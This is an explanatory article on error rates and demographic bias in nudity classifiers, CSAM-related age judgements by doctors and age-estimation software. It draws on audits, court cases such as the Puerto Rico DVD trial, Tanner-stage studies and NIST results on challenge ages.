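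Microsoft investigated after the journalists contacted it. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that the initial results did not suggest that these false positives occurred "at a disproportionately higher rate for women as compared with men". This is consistent with the results for the bra photographs, because a tool could make equally few mistakes on everyday pictures of men and women and still misjudge many pictures of underwear, which is rare among everyday pictures. The Guardian quotes no figures from Microsoft, so readers can't tell which pictures the company checked. By the time the journalists tested more photographs, Microsoft had replaced a demonstration page where anybody could upload a picture with one that required an account and some programming.

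The journalists suspected that such scores reduce how many people see a post. On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the picture of the women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and the picture of the men got 655. LinkedIn did not confirm that it had limited the post or that it used the tool the journalists had tested. The comparison involved only one post of each kind, so it justifies further investigation but not a firm conclusion.

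### Audits with thousands of pictures

Leu and colleagues ran a far larger test, though on different software. They gave more than 22,000 pictures of people to three classifiers that AI researchers use to filter training collections or the output of image generators. The pictures came from two public collections, GCC (captioned pictures gathered from the web) and MSCOCO (pictures of common objects and scenes). The researchers treated every picture as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive.

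| Classifier | Women flagged, GCC | Men flagged, GCC | Women flagged, MSCOCO | Men flagged, MSCOCO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

One classifier flagged almost 20% of the pictures of women in the web collection, but fewer than 1% of the pictures of men. Another treated men and women almost identically on MSCOCO. The bias is therefore avoidable, and Microsoft's reply about its own tool could be true.

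The web pictures are not matched pairs, so clothing would explain part of the gap if the women wore swimsuits more often than the men. Leu and colleagues found that most of the women in the flagged pictures were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them had traits traditionally regarded as feminine. This fits the idea that the bra raised Mauro's score by making him look more like a woman, although the audit did not include Microsoft's tool.

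Researchers used a method called RISE on two of the classifiers to find which parts of a picture affected the score. RISE hides random patches of the picture, has the classifier score it again each time, and maps the patches whose absence changes the score most. In effect, this makes hundreds of matched pairs from a single photograph, though they are rough because a face with a grey square over it is not a natural picture. The maps for CLIP-classifier concentrated on faces. In one picture, the map centred on a woman's face even though the man beside her was showing much more skin.

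Leu and colleagues concluded that women's faces were a stronger signal to the classifier than men's naked torsos. They based this on looking at maps rather than counting, so it is less certain than the error rates. If they are right, the classifier had learned a much poorer proxy for pornography than bare skin, because women's faces are as common in other images as they are in pornography.

The audit also compared ages, but only on the web collection. CLIP-classifier flagged 12.3 percent of pictures of people aged about 15 to 29, against 3.5 percent for those from 30 to 64. The other two classifiers flagged children under 15 most often, at 1.1 and 9.1 percent. The paper's text attributes these results to the wrong classifiers, but its figures are clear. The 1.1 percent is only eight of 745 pictures. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes, so bare skin may explain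 much of the result. Because the audit examined sex, skin tone and age separately, some of the apparent effect of age would be due to sex if the young adults in the collection were more often women.

Clothing has had no comparable audit since, as far as published work shows. *ASCG* (2026), a paper on keeping image generators from producing nudity, gives examples of how NudeNet, a widely used detector, can label swimwear and athletic clothing as unsafe, but it gives no rate. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on pictures chosen to be easy and found that it got only 68 to 73 percent right. The detector missed nudes as well as flagging harmless pictures, so excess caution does not explain all its errors. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) studied 26,400 computer-generated faces and cropped out the clothing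 to keep it from influencing the results. That was reasonable for a study of faces, but it means the study can't answer the question about the bra that the Guardian left open.

### Cosplay and school uniforms

Cosplay means dressing up as a fictional character, often from Japanese animation, where many of the heroes are teenagers. An adult cosplayer may wear a school uniform, a wig and ribbons. The uniform could lead a detector to underestimate the person's age, because people who wear one are usually under eighteen. It could also make a harmless picture seem more sexual, because some adult pornography uses school uniforms.

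Both effects are plausible, but there is little public evidence for either. No reported case seems to establish that a classifier penalised an adult for wearing a school uniform or dressing as a young character. Other cases may well have gone unreported, and platforms rarely explain their decisions in enough detail to confirm the cause.

The case of Mia Rios shows how little evidence is usually available. In September 2021, Rios, a 23-year-old student in California, posted pictures on TikTok of herself dressed as Asuka Langley Soryu, the young pilot from the series *Evangelion*. VICE's *A Black TikToker Was Accused of Appropriating a Japanese Character* reports that other users accused her of appropriating Japanese culture, and that some comments were openly racist. One user told her that a Black woman could not wear a Japanese school uniform because it sexualised Japanese people. TikTok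 then banned her account for violating its community guidelines.

TikTok did not answer VICE's questions about the reason for the ban, so it is unclear whether it had anything to do with sexual content or apparent age. The order of events suggests that hostile users reported her and that a moderator or an automatic procedure acted on the reports. A classifier could also have flagged the costume independently of any reports, in which case the timing was a coincidence. The first explanation seems more likely, but only because there is evidence of hostility and none that a classifier flagged the costume.

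Users can try to get someone banned by filing false reports. BuzzFeed News' *These Trans TikTok Creators Say Their Accounts Are Being Deleted Without Warning* quotes Tay Scheider, an 18-year-old from Florida who was not wearing a costume. After someone reused one of her videos, she was harassed and falsely reported many times, and woke one day to find her account banned. But she also said that TikTok often deleted harmless videos of hers, including ones in which she only smiled and wore make-up, so even in her case, false reports and TikTok's own moderation may both have contributed to the ban.

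Cosplayers were complaining about TikTok before Rios was banned. Nat B (2020) accused the company of deleting cosplay videos and banning their creators in *TikTok Needs to Stop Banning Cosplayers*, a petition with 852 supporters. The petition shows that some cosplayers were worried, but the signatures don't identify a specific video, rule or decision.

In a comment quoted by the Daily Dot, a plus-sized TikTok user described posting a video of herself in a bra and high-waisted leggings. She said TikTok removed it for "minor safety", then changed the reason to "adult nudity and sexual activity" after she appealed. If she remembers correctly, TikTok gave two incompatible reasons for removing the same video, so the stated rule is poor evidence of what the software detected. A reader who saw only the first notice would have concluded that a detector had mistaken her for a child.

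The other case involves small stature and no costume. In The Markup's *Every day that I don't get my TikTok account back* (2024), Violet, a woman with dwarfism, describes waking up to a notice that she did not appear to meet TikTok's minimum age of 13. A detector that treats a small body as a sign of childhood could have caused this mistake, but so could a report from a malicious or confused user.

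### Four photographs to test a costume

A matched-pair test could show whether a costume changes a detector's score, using only harmless pictures of fully dressed people. An adult and a child would each wear plain clothes in one picture and a school uniform in another, with the same pose, background and lighting in all four.

Two pictures of the adult would be enough to show that the costume matters, and the child's pictures help show why. The scores in this table are invented. The first two columns are for software that estimates whether a person is under eighteen, and the last is for software that checks for sexual content.

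| Picture | Under-18 score, face only | Under-18 score, face and costume | Sexual-content score affected by costume |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult, plain clothes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Adult, school uniform | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Child, plain clothes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Child, school uniform | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

In the first column the uniform makes no difference, as it should. In the second it raises the adult's score by 0.40 but the child's by only 0.08, because the child's face alone already produces a high score. In the third it raises both scores by 0.38, which would be an error for both, since none of the pictures is sexual.

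Some detectors return a single score that mixes age and sexual content. Even then, a uniform that mainly affects the adult's score would suggest that the software misjudged age. If it affects the adult's and child's scores about equally, that would suggest the software associates uniforms with sexual material.

The test should compare the detector's scores, not just whether it flags the pictures. A good detector will score all four far below any threshold for abuse material. A rise from 0.001 to 0.02 would not get any of them flagged, but a similar rise could get an adult cosplayer's beach photograph flagged if it already scored just under the threshold.

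A follow-up to Mauro's photographs could add three controls. Each person should pose several times in the same clothes, to show how much the score varies without a change of outfit. They should also wear a costume with no link to childhood, such as a nurse's uniform, in case the detector responds to costumes in general. Finally, they should hold the school uniform on a hanger. If that raises the score as much as wearing it does, the detector is responding to the garment and not to how old the person looks in it.

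The child is also smaller than the adult, so full-length pictures would mix the effect of the face with that of height and build. Head-and-shoulders pictures reduce the problem.

Testing one adult and one child is not enough, because a uniform may affect people's scores differently. Suppose it raises adults' scores by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between people. If the effect follows a bell curve, nearly a third of adults would score lower in the uniform, and a test on one of them would wrongly suggest that uniforms lower scores. With 64 adults, the uncertainty in the average (its standard error) would be 0.20 divided by the square root of 64, or 0.025, so a rise of 0.10 would be clear. The adults should at first be plainly middle-aged, because someone who looks sixteen in any clothes would introduce age-estimation errors, which need a separate test.

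Every picture in this test is lawful, although the children's parents would have to consent and the pictures should stay off public sites. Outsiders could run the test now on commercial age-estimation and nudity tools. Only the companies and organisations that control the CSAM classifiers could test those classifiers this way, and none appears to have published anything similar.

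## Young-looking adults judged to be minors by doctors

Some adults look under eighteen whatever they wear, and people misjudge their ages too. Courts have long asked doctors to estimate ages from pictures, so there is some evidence of how often trained people get this wrong, which is a useful standard for judging detectors. If a specialist can't tell a woman of nineteen from a girl of sixteen in a photograph, software may make the same mistake because the photograph doesn't contain enough information.

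### The trial in Puerto Rico

A New York man named Carlos bought several pornographic DVDs at a flea market in Venezuela. On the way home he passed through customs in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where an officer searched his backpack. Héctor Ramos-Vega, one of his federal public defenders, told the story in The Federal Lawyer (2010).

The customs officer, two federal agents and two paediatricians concluded that the actress in one of the films was a minor. Prosecutors charged Carlos with possessing and transporting child pornography. He faced five to twenty years in prison and, as a permanent resident, deportation.

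His lawyers looked up the actress, whose website address was on the DVD. A simple internet search gave her real name and date of birth, and they reached her through MySpace. She was 23 and had been 19 when she made the film.

At the trial, a paediatrician testified that she was "100 percent sure" the actress was under age. The defence then called the actress, who is 4 feet 10 inches tall and weighs 79 pounds. She gave the jury her date of birth, produced documents to prove it and identified herself in the film. The government asked for a recess, then moved to dismiss the charges.

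Ramos-Vega does not explain how the paediatrician reached her opinion, but she reportedly used the Tanner stages, a medical scale of physical development in puberty. The actress's small stature and youthful face may also have influenced the judgment, especially for the customs officer and the agents, who were not doctors. The film's title even included a warning not to be fooled by her face. All of these traits are proxies for being under eighteen, but the woman was an adult. This account comes from the defence, but the prosecution's decision to drop the case mid-trial supports it.

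Five people agreed that the actress was a minor, but if all five were responding to the same youthful appearance, the fifth opinion added little to the first. Her documents recorded her age, which the film did not show, and enough information about it was online for anyone with the DVD to start checking.

### Why a Tanner stage does not give an age

The Tanner stages divide physical development into five steps, from before puberty (stage 1) to adult development (stage 5). *Towards a method for determining age ranges from faces of juveniles*, a paper from a forensic laboratory in Milan, notes that most experts still judged age by sexual characteristics, although earlier studies had found this method too subjective.

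In a clinic, the doctor knows the child's age, examines the child to identify the stage of puberty, and compares it with the usual ages for that stage to see whether the child is developing early, late or on time. Tanner and Whitehouse (1976), in *Clinical longitudinal standards for height, weight, height velocity, weight velocity*, published such age limits for British children. They gave none for the last stage, writing that "Stage 5 has no age limits since it persists during adult life".

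An expert in court uses the procedure in reverse, judging a stage from a picture and then an age from the stage. This is difficult partly because the age ranges of the stages overlap widely. *Pattern of pubertal changes in Calabar, South South Nigeria* reports breast stages for 1,288 girls aged 6 to 18. The 134 girls aged 13 included some at all five stages, and the girls at stage 4 ranged in age from 9 to 17.

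The other obstacle is that data collected from children can't show how many adults look the same. In the Calabar data, 174 of the 176 girls at stage 5, or almost 99 percent, were under 18. The figure is that high because only two of the girls in the study were 18 and nobody was older, so it doesn't show that a person at stage 5 is almost certainly a minor. A classifier trained without enough young-looking adults would have the same gap in its data.

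Tanner himself objected to this use of his scale. In 1998 he and Arlan Rosenbloom, a specialist in children's hormones at the University of Florida, called it "wholly illegitimate" in a letter to the journal *Pediatrics*, as Reuters Health later reported. Oliván-Gonzalvo, Sánchez-Quiroz and de la Parte-Serna (2021) summarise the letter's reasons in *Use of Tanner stages to estimate chronological age in alleged child pornography*. No equation converts a stage into an age. Even with one, misjudging the stage would produce large errors in the age, and judging it from unstandardised pictures instead of an examination adds a further error of unknown size. The letter urged doctors not to give expert testimony about age on this basis.

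Doctors find staging difficult even with the patient in the room. According to *Skeletal Maturity Assessment in Pediatric ACL-Reconstruction*, a review of knee surgery in children, surgeons identify the correct stage less than 60 percent of the time and do worst at stage 3. Experienced paediatric clinicians can be reliable at stages 1 and 5, when the case is clear.

Some organisations convert stages into ages anyway. Gabrielli's *Pornografía infantil* (2019) reproduces a table that a Canadian hotline for reporting abuse images used in 2016, in which stage 4 means roughly 12 to 16 years for a girl. The hotline's analysts recorded stage 5 only when the child, or somebody who knew the child, had given the child's age. This was sensible because a picture at stage 5 could easily show an adult, but the table has no similar safeguard for an adult who appears to be at stage 4.

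In a case decided in 2012, by contrast, El Salvador's forensic institute said it could not determine the ages of people in seized photographs without a physical and dental examination. The court therefore could not establish that they were minors. Requiring an examination avoids convicting anyone on a guess, but if some of the people were sixteen, the law failed to protect them.

The difficulty arises mostly with older teenagers and young adults. Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues reviewed seven studies and concluded that stages 1 and 2 may support testimony that a person is under eighteen, though these stages don't show the person's exact age. They found the method ineffective from stage 3 on. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor at Istanbul Bilgi University, told Reuters Health that most prosecutions involve children under 12, for whom the difference between stages 4 and 5 is irrelevant.

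### Eleven women, judged in Italy and Germany

Cattaneo, Ritz Timme and colleagues (2009), in *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material*, tested how well experts judge the age of people past puberty. According to the 2021 review, they showed 11 photographs of 11 adult women, taken from authorised pornographic websites, to 25 medical specialists and 26 lay people. The table gives the share of judgements that put the women under eighteen, with the number of judges in brackets.

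| Judges | Italy | Germany |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forensic pathologists | 31% (5) | 49% (5) |
| Paediatricians | 73% (5) | 95% (3) |
| Gynaecologists | 69% (5) | 91% (2) |
| Lay people | 50% (13) | 76% (13) |

The paediatricians, whom a court might trust most, made the most mistakes in both countries. Gynaecologists, who treat many adults, did almost as badly, so the fact that nearly all paediatricians' patients are minors may not be the reason for their errors. The groups were also tiny. If each judge assessed every picture, the figure for German gynaecologists rests on 22 judgements by two people.

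Kloess and colleagues (2017), in *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, summarise the experiment by saying that medical experts were no better than lay people. That is roughly right if the professions are combined. The Italian specialists judged the women to be under eighteen about 58 percent of the time and the German specialists about 71 percent, compared with 50 and 76 percent for lay people. But the summary hides the large difference between pathologists and the other doctors.

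Kloess and colleagues also describe the pictures as showing older adolescents. If that were correct, some answers counted as mistakes would have been right. The review's more specific description, of adult women on authorised sites, seems more likely to be accurate.

The review concludes from these numbers that forensic pathologists were best at identifying the women's real age. The experiment can't establish that, because every woman was an adult and a judge who answered "adult" without looking would have got a perfect score. The pathologists may have seen more in the pictures, or they may have wanted stronger evidence before calling anybody a minor.

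All four German groups answered "under eighteen" more often than their Italian counterparts, by 18 to 26 percentage points. It seems unlikely that every German group was worse at judging age, so the gap suggests that such differences in caution matter. The German judges may have set a lower threshold for answering "under eighteen", as a company does when it would rather flag a harmless picture than miss a harmful one.

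### Stage 4 in magazine pictures

Experts in court commonly testify that stage 4 breast development shows a woman to be under eighteen. In *Tanner stage 4 breast development in adults* (2012), Rosenbloom, Rohrs and colleagues tested that claim on 547 *Playboy* centrefolds published between 1953 and 2007, chosen because the magazine was known for checking that its models were over eighteen. Four specialists in children's hormones independently assigned each picture to stage 4 or stage 5.

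All four chose stage 4 for 17 pictures, three did so for 36, two for 39 and only one for 53. So at least one specialist assigned stage 4 to 145 pictures, or 26.5 percent. (The published abstract gives the total as 153, but its percentage and its separate counts both fit 145.)

Nobody in this experiment estimated an age, so the 26.5 percent would be the share of women wrongly called minors only if an expert also believed that stage 4 means under eighteen. It is also the share of pictures that at least one of four specialists rated stage 4, whereas a defendant usually faces one expert. The specialists chose stage 4 in 307 of 2,188 ratings, so the average specialist chose it for 14 percent of the pictures. The 26.5 percent figure is relevant if prosecutors can consult several experts and call the most helpful one.

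The specialists disagreed a great deal, but they were not just guessing. If each had chosen stage 4 at random for 14 percent of the pictures, all four would have chosen it for fewer than one picture on average. They all chose it for 17, so something in those pictures must have looked like stage 4 to everyone.

Either the women's bodies or the photography could explain the result. Chuck Kleinhans of Northwestern University pointed out to Reuters Health that the models wore full body make-up and that the magazine carefully posed, lit and retouched them. Rosenbloom replied that the models tended to be well-endowed, which if anything biased the sample against his claim. He also said the study was not designed to determine how many women remain at stage 4. The paper still concludes that a "substantial number" do, but retouched pictures can't establish that.

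The researchers did the judging themselves and knew that all the women were adults. Rosenbloom had also testified for defendants in such cases, and he told Reuters Health that people often get convicted of "felonious bad taste". These facts could have made the judges more inclined to see stage 4. The main objection to the courtroom claim still holds, though, because it requires only that some adult women look to a specialist as if they are at stage 4.

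### Ten pictures chosen to look young

In his next experiment, published in 2013, Rosenbloom did ask for age estimates. He showed 16 specialists in children's hormones ten pictures, each of a different adult woman, from legal pornographic websites that promoted youthful looks. Of their 160 estimates, 69 percent were under eighteen, according to Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues.

The choice of pictures explains much of this figure. The websites' operators had already chosen women who look young, and Rosenbloom then selected from those sites. If one adult woman in fifty looked as young as these ten, and doctors judged all the others correctly, they would mistake only about 1.4 percent of adult women for minors.

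The 160 estimates are also less informative than they sound, because they cover only ten women, each accounting for a tenth of the result. Replacing one whom every specialist misjudged with one whom nobody misjudged would lower the overall figure from 69 to 59 percent.

Still, these are the right pictures for studying disputed prosecutions, because nobody calls an expert to estimate an age that is obvious. The film in Puerto Rico came from the same part of the market, and its actress was as clear a borderline case as any of the ten. A specialist's opinion that a woman like her is under eighteen is poor evidence.

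How poor depends on how many real minors doctors recognise. Rosenbloom and Cattaneo could not measure this because their pictures contained only adults, so they could find only false positives. The table uses an invented figure of 90 percent for the minors doctors recognise, and 69 percent for the young-looking adults they misjudge.

| Adults among 100 disputed pictures | Adults called minors | Minors called minors | Share of "minor" verdicts that are wrong |
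|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 6.9 | 81 | 8% |
| 50 | 34.5 | 45 | 43% |
| 90 | 62.1 | 9 | 87% |

The doctors' skill is the same in all three rows. To judge how far to trust them, a court therefore also needs to know how many of the disputed pictures show adults, which it can rarely find out.

One older experiment in the review, reported by Berkowitz and two colleagues in 1997, did use pictures of real minors. Three paediatricians assessed the ages of 44 children and adolescents in 33 photographs that the authorities had seized. All three gave the same age for 20 percent of them and ages within two years of each other for 76 percent. The review gives no true ages, so these figures show only how closely the doctors agreed. Two years is also a wide margin near the legal limit, where one doctor could answer seventeen and another nineteen.

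Faces may be a better guide than Tanner stages. Ratnayake, Obertová and colleagues (2014), in *The juvenile face as a suitable age indicator in child pornography cases*, showed experts frontal face photographs of 50 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. The experts' estimates were off by 1.63 years on average, slightly more than a computer program's. The researchers concluded that faces allow reasonably accurate age estimates up to eighteen.

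This is the best evidence in favour of judging age by eye, and it comes from people whose real ages the researchers knew. It does not cover the mistake made in Puerto Rico very well, because nobody in the photographs was older than 19, so the results could not include a woman of 25 who looks 16. The average error of 1.63 years is also small enough to tell a child of 7 from one of 12, but it is nearly as large as the gap between 17 and 19.

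Where documents exist, they establish a person's age far better than any of these methods. *The Use of Age Assessment in the Context of Child Migration* lists birth certificates and immunisation records among the evidence to look for and warns against determining a child's age from physical appearance. But many migrants have no papers, and the people in seized photographs are often unidentified, so their records can't be looked up.

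### When looking under eighteen is enough

All these results count it as an error when a doctor judged an adult woman to be a minor. In 1999 T. J. Kutz disputed this in a letter to *Pediatrics*. According to a summary by Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues, Kutz argued that the law required only the *appearance* of a minor, so a doctor could reasonably describe a person's general appearance, including the Tanner stage.

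In the letter, Kutz accepted several of the criticisms, advising great care with anyone who seems to be at stage 3 or higher and admitting that stages 3 to 5 are hard to tell apart in pornographic photographs and that the scale does not apply to populations Tanner never studied.

The argument is sound where the law depends on appearance. Richard Wortley of University College London told Reuters Health in 2012 that a court had found "appear to be" too imprecise and made chronological age the criterion. He said most legislation internationally uses it too. Wortley did not name the case, but his description fits *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, which the US Supreme Court decided three years after Kutz wrote.

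The legal outcome for the same DVD would depend on where customs officers found it. US federal law went by the actress's real age, so the documents cleared Carlos and the paediatrician was wrong. In an EU country that punishes depictions of people who appear to be children, even if they are adults, the documents would not have helped him, and a paediatrician who testified that the actress looked under eighteen might have been right. In a neighbouring country that exempts adults, the documents would have cleared him.

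In the Puerto Rico case, small stature and a youthful face were proxies for the intended category. Under a rule about apparent age, those features are part of the category, so a detector that responds to them is following the rule.

Kutz's argument doesn't justify the paediatrician's testimony that the actress *was* under age, which was false in all three places. Under an apparent-age rule, testimony that somebody looks sixteen is relevant, but it doesn't establish that person's actual age.

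Such a rule also gives doctors less authority than Kutz seems to assume. It isn't obvious why a paediatrician's impression of how old somebody looks should count for more than a juror's. The difference between stages 4 and 5 would hardly matter, since few ordinary viewers would notice it. Cattaneo's lay judges might be the better guide, but half of the Italian judgements and three quarters of the German ones put the women under eighteen. An apparent-age law would have to specify whose impression counts and how many viewers must share it.

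There is a case for covering people who appear to be minors. Prosecutors often can't identify the person in a picture, so requiring proof of age will let some people keep pictures of real sixteen-year-olds, as may have happened in El Salvador. But covering apparent minors harms defendants like Carlos and adults who look young. Without an exception for proven adults, the actress could not lawfully have appeared in such a film at 19, or at 30 if she still looked the same.

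## Young-looking adults judged by age-estimation software

Age-estimation software uses much the same evidence as the doctors did, but researchers can test it on millions of faces whose ages they know. Those tests include adults and minors, so they can show both adults mistaken for minors and minors mistaken for adults.

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes age estimation in three steps in a 2026 briefing. A service captures a picture of a face, software converts the face into a list of numbers, and a model trained on faces of known age uses those numbers to estimate the person's age. The last step often uses probabilities. The model in *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) assigns a probability to every age from 0 to 101, then averages the ages, weighted by those probabilities.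 If it gave a face an even chance of being 16 or 24, it would report 20, even though it had given that age a probability of zero.

Every estimate of age from a face relies on proxies such as skin texture, proportions and the shapes of features. These change with age at different rates in different people, so an adult whose features have changed slowly will tend to get a low estimate.

The usual measure of accuracy is mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and real age, regardless of direction. If the software estimates the ages of three 20-year-olds as 17, 22 and 24, it is off by 3, 2 and 4 years, so the mean absolute error is 3 years. A model that estimated everyone as three years too old would therefore have the same error as one that estimated everyone as three years too young, but only the second would mistake 20-year-olds for minors.

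### An adult of 20 and a cut-off at 18

If a model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 years, its mean absolute error is about 2.4 years. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) measured errors of roughly that size for the best algorithms on people aged 18 to 24. They ran the tests for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which continues to test new algorithms.

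An adult aged exactly 20 is two years, or two thirds of a standard deviation, above the cut-off. In a normal distribution, about 25 percent of estimates fall further than that below the true age, so the software would judge about one in four such adults to be a minor. The chance of this error falls to 9 percent at 22 and 1 percent at 25. On a person's eighteenth birthday it is 50 percent, whatever the standard deviation, because half of the estimates fall below the true age.

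A better model reduces these mistakes but doesn't remove them. Yoti, a supplier of such software, reports a mean absolute error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17, according to POST. If a model had the same error on 20-year-olds, it would still estimate that 11 percent of them were under 18.

These figures are averages over many people, and the software probably misjudges some people far more than others. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself almost every day since 2000, and Hanaoka and colleagues ran 1,991 of the portraits through the algorithms. Even in the best case, the errors had a standard deviation of more than two years, although the camera and pose hardly changed for long periods. The six algorithms in the original test also overestimated Kalina's age in nearly every picture, often by about five years.

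An adult who looks young presumably has the opposite of Kalina's problem. Taking another selfie may fix an error caused by the lighting that day, but it won't help much if the software underestimates their age in every picture.

### Challenge ages

A cut-off at 18 would also let some minors through. In the example above, 37 percent of people aged exactly 17 would get an estimate of 18 or more. Reducing that to 1 percent would require a cut-off of 24, which would block 91 percent of adults aged 20.

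Services call such a raised cut-off a *challenge age*. Anyone whose estimated age is below it has to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document. According to POST, British services that must confirm a user is over 18 commonly use a challenge age of 25.

By August 2025, NIST's results covered 33 algorithms. The table shows the share of people that four of them would stop at a challenge age of 25. The photographs come from US immigration offices, and the figures are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth.

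| Real age | idemia-002 | regula-000 | yoti-003 | hzailu-001 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 | 98% | 98% | 93% | 48% |
| 18 | 97% | 96% | 91% | 41% |
| 19 | 94% | 92% | 84% | 34% |
| 20 | 90% | 88% | 76% | 28% |

The algorithm hzailu-001 would stop the fewest young adults, but it also lets through about half of the 17-year-olds. The two algorithms best at stopping 17-year-olds also stop nearly all 18-year-olds.

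Most of this burden on adults comes from the rule rather than from estimation errors. With a challenge age of 25, even a perfect estimator would stop a 20-year-old. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated that regula-000 would stop 12.6 percent of adults aged 18 to 71, counting each age equally. A perfect estimator would stop 13.0 percent, because seven of those 54 ages are below 25.

The totals are so close partly because errors cancel out. Some 23-year-olds get through, while some 27-year-olds who look young for their age do not. The seven-year margin is necessary only because the software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old.

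Being stopped is a minor inconvenience for an adult if the other check works, though it takes time and means handing over a document. The harm can be greater when the service acts on the estimate directly. In January 2026, the games platform Roblox began requiring an age check for its chat feature, using either a selfie or, for users 13 and over, an identity document. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* mentions a 23-year-old whose age the system estimated as 16 or 17, and an 18-year-old it placed between 13 and 15.

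With the bell curve above, about 5 percent of 23-year-olds would get an estimate below 18, so a few such reports don't show that anything unusual went wrong. But Roblox limits users to chatting with others of about the same age, so mistaking an adult for a minor can put children at risk by letting the adult chat with them.

### Missing one minor in a hundred

Investigators who search seized devices for abuse material have even stronger reasons for caution. Gaul and colleagues, who designed their detector for such searches, argue that missing a minor may leave a case of abuse undiscovered, while a false alarm "only means" that an officer looks at the picture and notices the mistake. They therefore chose a threshold at which the detector misses 1 percent of minors, which they call a false-adult rate of 1 percent.

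The training set of about 300,000 faces and the main test set of about 39,000 were drawn from several public collections. A second test set has about 20,000 pictures with difficult poses, strong expressions or poor image quality. An ordinary age estimator needed a cut-off of 32 instead of 18 to miss only 1 percent of the minors in the main test. At that cut-off, anyone the software estimated to be 31 would count as a possible minor, and only 45 percent of the flagged faces belonged to minors.

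The researchers then added an output trained to separate people under 18 from adults, which raised precision to 58 percent. After further changes, the model they examined most closely scored 56 percent on the main test and 51 percent on the difficult pictures.

These percentages depend on the share of minors in each test. If a quarter of the faces in the main test were minors, a precision of 56 percent would mean that the detector flagged about 26 percent of the adults. In a collection where only one face in a hundred was a minor's, the same detector would have a precision of about 4 percent.

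A false alarm does little harm only if the officer can recognise it. That is easy when the software has flagged a 30-year-old man because the picture was blurred. It is harder when the software has flagged a 19-year-old woman who looks 16, because the officer is judging the same face, and specialist doctors have often misjudged the age of women like her. Challenge ages are tolerable in a shop or on a website because an adult who looks too young can show identification, but an officer cannot ask an unidentified person in a photograph for a passport.

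Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Gaul and colleagues left faces aged 15 to 20 out of this model's loss for the under-18 output. They reasoned that somebody aged 17 years and 11 months looks much like somebody aged 18 years and one month, and that forcing the model to separate them could confuse it. These faces still helped train the age estimate, which shares most of the network with the under-18 output.

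The under-18 output was therefore never directly trained to treat a 19-year-old as an adult. Leaving out these ages improved under-18 detection on the difficult pictures but made it slightly worse on the main test, so the benefit is uncertain. The omission may not cause many more young adults to be wrongly flagged, since a threshold low enough to flag nearly every 17-year-old will flag most 19-year-olds anyway.

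The exclusion also depends on real age, not apparent age. A 25-year-old woman who could pass for 16 is still included in the loss as an adult, though collections of ordinary faces probably contain few people like her.

### A model trained on few minors

Public collections of faces contain far more adults than children. Gaul and colleagues compensated by showing their model the rarer ages more often. *Technical Report* (Bouchaud, 2025), an audit for the research group AI Forensics, describes AgeVerif, a company that provides age checks to pornographic websites and apparently made no such correction. Its selfie check uses an open-source model from 2019, and only about 7 percent of the faces in that model's training data were minors. The model's developer had not trained it to separate minors from adults.

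An age-estimation model trained mostly on adults tends to guess too high when its estimate is uncertain, so it lets minors through. The harm to adults who look young comes when a company raises the cut-off age to compensate.

AgeVerif used a cut-off of 20 in France, 25 in Germany and 23 in most other countries, so somebody whose estimated age was 24 could enter a site in France but not in Germany. Bouchaud tested the model on UTKFace, a public collection of faces labelled with ages. A cut-off of 20 let through 9 percent of minors and blocked 9 percent of adults. A cut-off of 25 let through 4 percent of minors and blocked 27 percent of adults.

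The developer had used UTKFace in training, so the model may do worse on faces that weren't in its training data. But Bouchaud tested only the model, and AgeVerif's full system takes the median of several estimates from a webcam, which should remove some of the random variation.

### Sex and region of birth

The audit also found that errors among adults differed by ethnic group. On a second collection, FairFace, the model estimated that 34 percent of East Asian adults aged 20 to 29 were under 20, compared with 30 percent of Southeast Asian and 18 percent of white adults. Some of the gap could arise if the East Asian adults in this ten-year range were younger than the others. Bouchaud also warns that the labels may contain errors. The gap of 16 percentage points between East Asian and white adults is still large enough to take seriously.

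NIST has tested much newer algorithms, but its main tables by sex and region cover the opposite mistake, in which the software estimates that a 17-year-old is 25 or older. The algorithm regula-000 made this mistake with 7 percent of girls born in East Africa, 2 percent of those born in Eastern Europe and 1.3 percent of those born in East Asia. For boys from these regions, the rate was 0.3 percent or less. Most algorithms made the mistake more often with girls, but neurotechnology-000 made it with 76 percent of East African boys and 39 percent of East African girls.

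Software would rarely take adult women from East Africa for minors if it simply overestimated their ages. If its estimates are more scattered for this group, however, it will more often take women for minors and girls for adults. Hanaoka and colleagues report that mean absolute error is generally higher for women, which fits either explanation.

Asylum authorities have a similar gap to consider. *UK facial age estimation plan faces renewed accuracy and bias scrutiny* (ID Tech Wire, 2026) reports that software in British government trials estimated that more than half of West African 16-year-olds were 18 or older, compared with fewer than a quarter of Eastern European 16-year-olds. These figures also concern minors, so they can't show how often the software misjudged adults.

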